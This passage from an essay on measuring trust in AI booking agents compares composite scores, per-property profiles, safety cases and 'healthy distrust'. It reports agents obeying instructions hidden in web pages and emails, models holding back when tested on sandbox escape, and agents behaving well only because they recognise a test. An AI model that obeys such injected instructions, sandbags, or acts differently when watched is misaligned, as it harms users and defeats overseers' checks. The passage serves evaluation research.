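| F | 95 | 10 | 95 | 86.5 | 86.5 |

Agent E might obey an instruction that a dishonest hotel has hidden in its web page, but its average score is slightly higher than agent D's. Nag and colleagues therefore cap the composite score at 30 if security, faithful reporting or "execution integrity" falls below 30. This cap puts agent E far behind agent D.

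The cap doesn't affect agent F, because a low alignment score doesn't trigger it. A low execution integrity score does, although execution integrity has the lowest weight and concerns only whether the agent strayed from the expected way of working. An agent that books the right trip in a very roundabout way could therefore end up with 30, while agent F keeps 86.5. The cap also makes the composite score drop abruptly. If agent E's security score fell from 30 to 29.9, its composite would fall from 89.8 to 30. Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula avoids this because it multiplies its terms, so the result falls steadily as any one of them approaches zero.

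Nag and colleagues tried their method on five models and nine tasks, running each model once on each task. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average, 95.1, followed by GPT-5 with 80.6. Claude Sonnet 5 judged every run, including its own, which Nag and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet calibrated the weights against evidence.

Nag and colleagues' software also classifies the agent's behaviour, and the classes can conflict with the scores. In the email task, a message contained a hidden malicious instruction. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 but was classed as "unsafe compliance", meaning it understood the instruction and carried it out anyway. GPT-5 scored only 30 but was classed as "safe by incompetence". In a trip-planning task, which Nag and colleagues describe as a harmless control, three models scored 90 or 91, yet the software classed two as unsafely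 compliant and the third as safe and correct. The classes may be wrong here rather than the scores, but someone who saw only the scores wouldn't know to check.

The classes separate two kinds of poor result. Sarvam 105B averaged 57.6 and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 45.7. Sarvam complied with something unsafe in four of nine tasks, while Llama avoided harm in five tasks only because it failed to understand them. In the socio-cognitive model's terms, Sarvam's results raise more doubt about willingness and Llama's about competence. Better tools might help Llama but make Sarvam more dangerous.

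### Profiles

Qi and colleagues avoid a single score for all purposes and report five properties separately. Reliability means completing legitimate tasks, and robustness means withstanding hostile or faulty input. Safety means respecting permissions. Social-ethical alignment covers fairness and resistance to manipulation, and operational integrity covers coping with tight limits and broken tools. They tested 13 models as agents in 100 simulated scenarios and calculated the share of scenarios without a violation for each property. For comparison, they also calculated an overall failure rate in which more dangerous failures count for more. Two of the models came out as follows:

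| | Llama-3.1-70B | Kimi-K2-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 100% | 100% |
| Robustness | 100% | 60% |
| Safety | 14% | 14% |
| Social-ethical alignment | 28% | 61% |
| Operational integrity | 100% | 100% |
| Overall failure rate (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The overall rates are almost equal, but the models would suit different uses. The cardholder has reason to prefer Llama if her agent has to read unknown hotels' websites, because the robustness scenarios included instructions hidden in documents. A company that wanted help with job applications would care more about fairness. Neither model looks ready for a payment card, since each stayed within its permissions in only 3 of 22 safety scenarios. All 13 models scored at least 88% for reliability, but the median for safety was 23% and only three exceeded 50%, so a test of harmless tasks would have revealed little about these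 weaknesses.

A profile can also help to predict which remedy will work. Qi and colleagues labelled all tool output as untrusted data and added a confirmation step before risky actions. GPT-oss-120B's overall failure rate fell from 0.48 to zero, but Qwen3-32B's fell only from 0.46 to 0.44. Qwen3-32B had already resisted every hidden instruction. Its failures came mostly from users directly asking for something improper, which labelling tool output doesn't address. The experiment used simulated tools, so the improvements might be smaller in real use.

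The disadvantage of a profile is that readers have to weigh the properties themselves. Unless one agent is at least as good as another on every property, they must decide how much robustness is worth how much fairness, a decision that the designer of a composite score would have made for everyone. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* gives a reason to leave this decision to the person who relies on the agent. A developer who reads an agent's correction to a program before accepting it mainly needs evidence that such corrections are right and fit the program. If the agent installs the correction unread, she also needs to know how bad a failure could be and whether anyone would notice. The cardholder is in a similar position when she stops asking the agent for suggestions and lets it buy things for her.

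Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a profile for a single installation of an agent, including its model, harness, tools and access rights. The profile's claim that the agent works reliably applies only to the stated level of autonomy, setting, kinds of action and controls. They wrote the categories for banks, but the form would suit a booking agent. Its developer might claim that the agent reliably books European business trips, with the user's approval of each payment and a cap of €2,000. The claim would also list what the agent may not do, such as buy non-refundable tickets or send out the passport scan.

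Hsu and colleagues use floors, which are conditions the agent must pass, and evidence levels instead of a composite score. One failed safety floor blocks the profile, however good the average performance is. They rate the strength of the evidence for autonomy, setting, actions and controls from 1 to 3, and use the lowest of the four ratings as the headline level. An agent with levels 3, 3, 3 and 1 therefore has a headline level of 1, although the average is 2.5. Each entry shows whether somebody measured it, took it from the configuration or a document, or merely attested to it, and is marked "absent" if there is no evidence.

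The profile also lists changes that invalidate it. In one example, a supplier releases a new model version and the bank suspends the agent's profile until someone retests the agent. Observed behaviour can also change a profile. If the records show that users approve every action by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would treat the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. They recommend occasionally testing users with a harmless but wrong proposal to see whether they notice. This work is still a draft, and Hsu and colleagues do not yet know whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same way, or whether the profile predicts real incidents.

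### Safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted them to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. A developer might argue, for instance, that a system is completely unable to cause one, or that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one.

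The cardholder could write a small safety case for the claim that her agent can't lose her more than €400 on this trip:

- The bank refuses any payment that would take the total above €2,000.
- The booking tool accepts only refundable flights and rooms.
- Cancellation fees for such a trip come to no more than €400.
- The agent has no other way to pay.

She can check each premise separately, and none of them concerns the agent's willingness. This is an advantage over an average, which would have to include a score for willingness or leave it out with no sign of the omission. In an argument, one fact can make another unnecessary. Here, the bank's cap limits spending whether or not the agent is willing to respect the budget. But to claim that the agent will book a *good* trip, she would need a premise about its willingness, and the case would show that she has little to support it.

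An argument can also look stronger than it is. If a case needs five independent premises and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five hold is only 77%. A premise may also be missing from the case, as the list above leaves out the possibility that an airline might pay its refunds in vouchers. An author who wants the agent approved has little reason to look for such gaps, so somebody else should try to find them.

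In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation.

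OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by November. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI reasons much as the cardholder does about the €400. It can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on isolating the model and trains without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a good way to test the premise that the isolation works, provided that the models really try, because the isolation would seem better than it is if they held back.

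The safety case has to change as the model gains access to more systems, because an agent isolated from them is of little use to an employee or customer. OpenAI says that alignment and controls on the system become more important as this access grows. The safety case therefore depends more on the model's disposition, which is the hardest thing to measure, just as the model becomes able to do more damage.

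### Which measurement supports which belief

The cardholder could organise any of these methods around the terms of Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, draw on the same tradition when they suggest that language agents should base statements of confidence on evidence from the specific task and on demonstrated performance. Evidence for one belief can be of little use for another, so it helps to match them:

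| Belief | Best available measurement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Current prices and vacancies, and a check that the booking and payment tools work | Whether the room will still be free when the agent pays |
| Competence | Repeated runs on trips with known good answers, in the app she will use, with separate results for each kind of trip | Rare kinds of trip, and the effect of the next update |
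| Willingness | Many varied tests in which the agent could serve someone else's interests, such as those of a hotel that pays commission | Temptations that nobody tested, and whether the agent behaved well because it recognised a test |
| Persistence | Long tasks with setbacks and conflicting instructions, in the same app | Whether it will keep to a different instruction, and whether a failure came from losing track rather than changing goals |

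The gaps are not equally serious. She can reduce uncertainty about competence and persistence by running more tests of the right kind, and she can check opportunity again just before booking. More tests of willingness, however, may add little if the agent recognises them as tests.

### A range instead of a number

Suppose she has tested an agent and arrived at the following figures, all of which are invented. Opportunity is 0.95, ability lies between 0.85 and 0.94, and persistence between 0.75 and 0.88. Nobody has measured the agent's intention, so she allows anything from 0.50 to 0.99. She multiplies the lowest figures and then the highest, assuming as the formula does that the terms are independent:

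lowest degree of trust = 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.50 × 0.75 ≈ 0.30

highest degree of trust = 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.99 × 0.88 ≈ 0.78

If she knew that the intention was 0.99, the range would shrink to between 0.60 and 0.78. If instead she measured ability and persistence perfectly and found them in the middle of their ranges, it would still run from 0.35 to 0.69. Most of her uncertainty therefore comes from intention, the one term without a measurement. Her lower limit of 0.50 for intention is also optimistic, because without any evidence she has no good reason to exclude 0.20.

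An average would hide the missing value for intention. The opportunity figure and the midpoints for ability and persistence average 0.89, which might be the composite score if intention were skipped. A profile of the kind Hsu and colleagues propose would show that the value for intention is missing.

She may still be able to decide, because the range matters only where it crosses the degree of trust she needs. On the earlier figures for this trip, she needs 0.77 if a failure could cost her €2,000, and hardly any of the range reaches that. Knowing the agent's intention exactly would probably not make her delegate, so she shouldn't spend much on finding out. If a failure could cost €400, she needs 0.40, and the range lies on both sides of it. A measurement could then settle the matter, because if it showed that the intention was at least 0.67, her trust would reach 0.40 even with her lowest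 figures for ability and persistence.

The other solution is to reduce the loss. With a maximum loss of €250, she would need a degree of trust of only 0.29, which is below the whole range, so she could delegate without knowing more about the agent's intention. A safety case uses the same reasoning, but it works only if the lower limit for intention is right. If the intention were really 0.20, the degree of trust could be as low as 0.12.

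### Who vouches for the measurements?

So far the cardholder has done the testing herself. Most people will read somebody else's results, and the most convenient source is the company that sells the agent. Hsu and colleagues sort evidence into three levels according to who vouches for it. At level 1, the institution that uses the agent compiles a profile from its own documents and settings, without running any tests. At level 2, the institution tests the agent, and at level 3, a qualified independent assessor does.

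The assessor uses the same testing software as the institution, so the assessment protects readers against misreported results, but much less against tests that miss important failures. If a test of booking agents contains no hotel that pays commission, an independent assessor who runs it won't find a bias towards such hotels either. Hsu and colleagues leave open what qualifies an assessor, how to deal with conflicts of interest, and whether the assessor works on site or receives the evidence elsewhere.

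Access and independence can be hard to combine. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, depended on access that OpenAI granted. An evaluator who sees only the finished agent doesn't depend much on the developer's goodwill, but may miss what happened in training. Evaluators who worked permanently inside a laboratory could follow a model through training and see minor incidents that never reach the public. But they would depend on the company for daily access, and might come to share its view of which problems matter. Their findings would be more credible if the company could not choose the evaluators or veto what they publish.

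OpenAI's own reviews don't meet that standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These groups can stop a release, which is valuable, but outsiders have to take their judgement on trust.

A law could give outsiders access that doesn't depend on a company's consent. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asks for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, based on a model's capabilities. The company intends to keep supporting state laws until Congress acts. A company's support for regulation isn't evidence that its agents are safe, and how much a law helped would depend largely on whether it required independent tests or only more documents.

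With an assessor's signature, the cardholder places part of her trust in an institution instead of the agent. She needs to believe that the assessor is competent to test booking agents, is willing to fail a paying client, and will keep testing after every update. These are the same beliefs she needed to hold about the agent, but they are easier to justify than a belief in an agent's willingness because they are about people, whom she can hold responsible.

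But this doesn't fill the gap in her calculation. If no test can narrow the range for the agent's intention, an honest assessor can only sign a report that gives it as 0.50 to 0.99. Relying on institutions also means that one mistake can affect many people. Hsu and colleagues describe platforms on which companies build large numbers of agents. These agents' profiles all depend on a single profile for the platform, so an error in that profile leaves the others unsupported.

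### Can a well-measured system deserve distrust?

Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that even a system that meets every technical requirement can deserve distrust. In their example, a health insurer uses an AI system to estimate how likely a person is to fall ill, and raises her premium or refuses to cover her. Independent agencies have certified the system, but she may still be right to distrust it because the insurer earns more if the estimates are too high. According to Paaßen and colleagues, this holds even if the insurer doesn't overcharge anyone. She may also not know how the system works, or think that no machine should make such a decision.

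Paaßen and colleagues regard distrust as a person's wary attitude to the way somebody uses a system in a particular setting, not as a property of the system. A patient might welcome the same estimates from her doctor. Distrust can also exist alongside trust. For example, a cardholder might trust a booking agent to get the dates right but distrust its choice of hotels because its developer takes commission.

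A defender of measurement can answer that the certificate covered the wrong things. An auditor can check whether the insurer's estimates are too high by comparing them with how many people later fell ill, and a tester can check whether the booking agent favours certain hotels by comparing its choices with the best ones available. Good results should reduce the distrust, though the financial motive remains a reason to repeat the test after every update. So the claim that distrust is justified whatever the facts about overcharging is too strong as far as accuracy is concerned.

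But accurate estimates don't answer the objection to how the insurer uses them. If the system correctly predicts that a woman will fall ill, the insurer can charge her more, so better accuracy may make her worse off. Trust in the socio-cognitive sense requires the trustor to want the result that the trustee brings about, and she doesn't want a higher premium. Because the system's job isn't to serve her interests, no measurement of how well it does its job can give her a reason to trust it with them.

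Paaßen and colleagues explain why the woman's position differs from the insurer's using the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk, which comes from one's own decision, and danger, which comes from outside. The insurer takes a risk when it adopts the system, but the woman faces a danger because she never chose it. The cardholder who picks her own booking agent takes a risk she can weigh, while an employee whose company requires her to use that agent faces a danger. Even if the agent performs exactly as its profile claims, the employee may end up with a five o'clock flight because the company cares about the fare and not about her sleep.

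Healthy distrust can be difficult to tell from prejudice, especially as Paaßen and colleagues count unease that a person can't fully explain as healthy distrust. Because nobody can doubt everything at once, every distrust relies on trusting something else, and they suggest asking whether that deserves trust. A doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis because it contradicts her experience of the disease has a reasonable basis. So does a traveller who has flown the route for years and finds the agent's fares suspiciously high, but not one who dislikes the agent's name. Paaßen and colleagues recognise that people without experience of the task may have nothing to base their distrust on, although they may need distrust most.

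They also consider the objection that distrust delays useful systems. They answer that past cases of discrimination, data theft and surveillance justify taking the time to discuss each new use. This answer is more convincing for an insurer's decisions about sick people than for an agent that suggests refundable hotels. They also concede that people often can't act on their distrust, because their employer or a welfare office requires them to use the system. More test results wouldn't help the employee with the early flight much. She would gain more from a say in what the company asks the agent to do, or from permission to book the trip herself.
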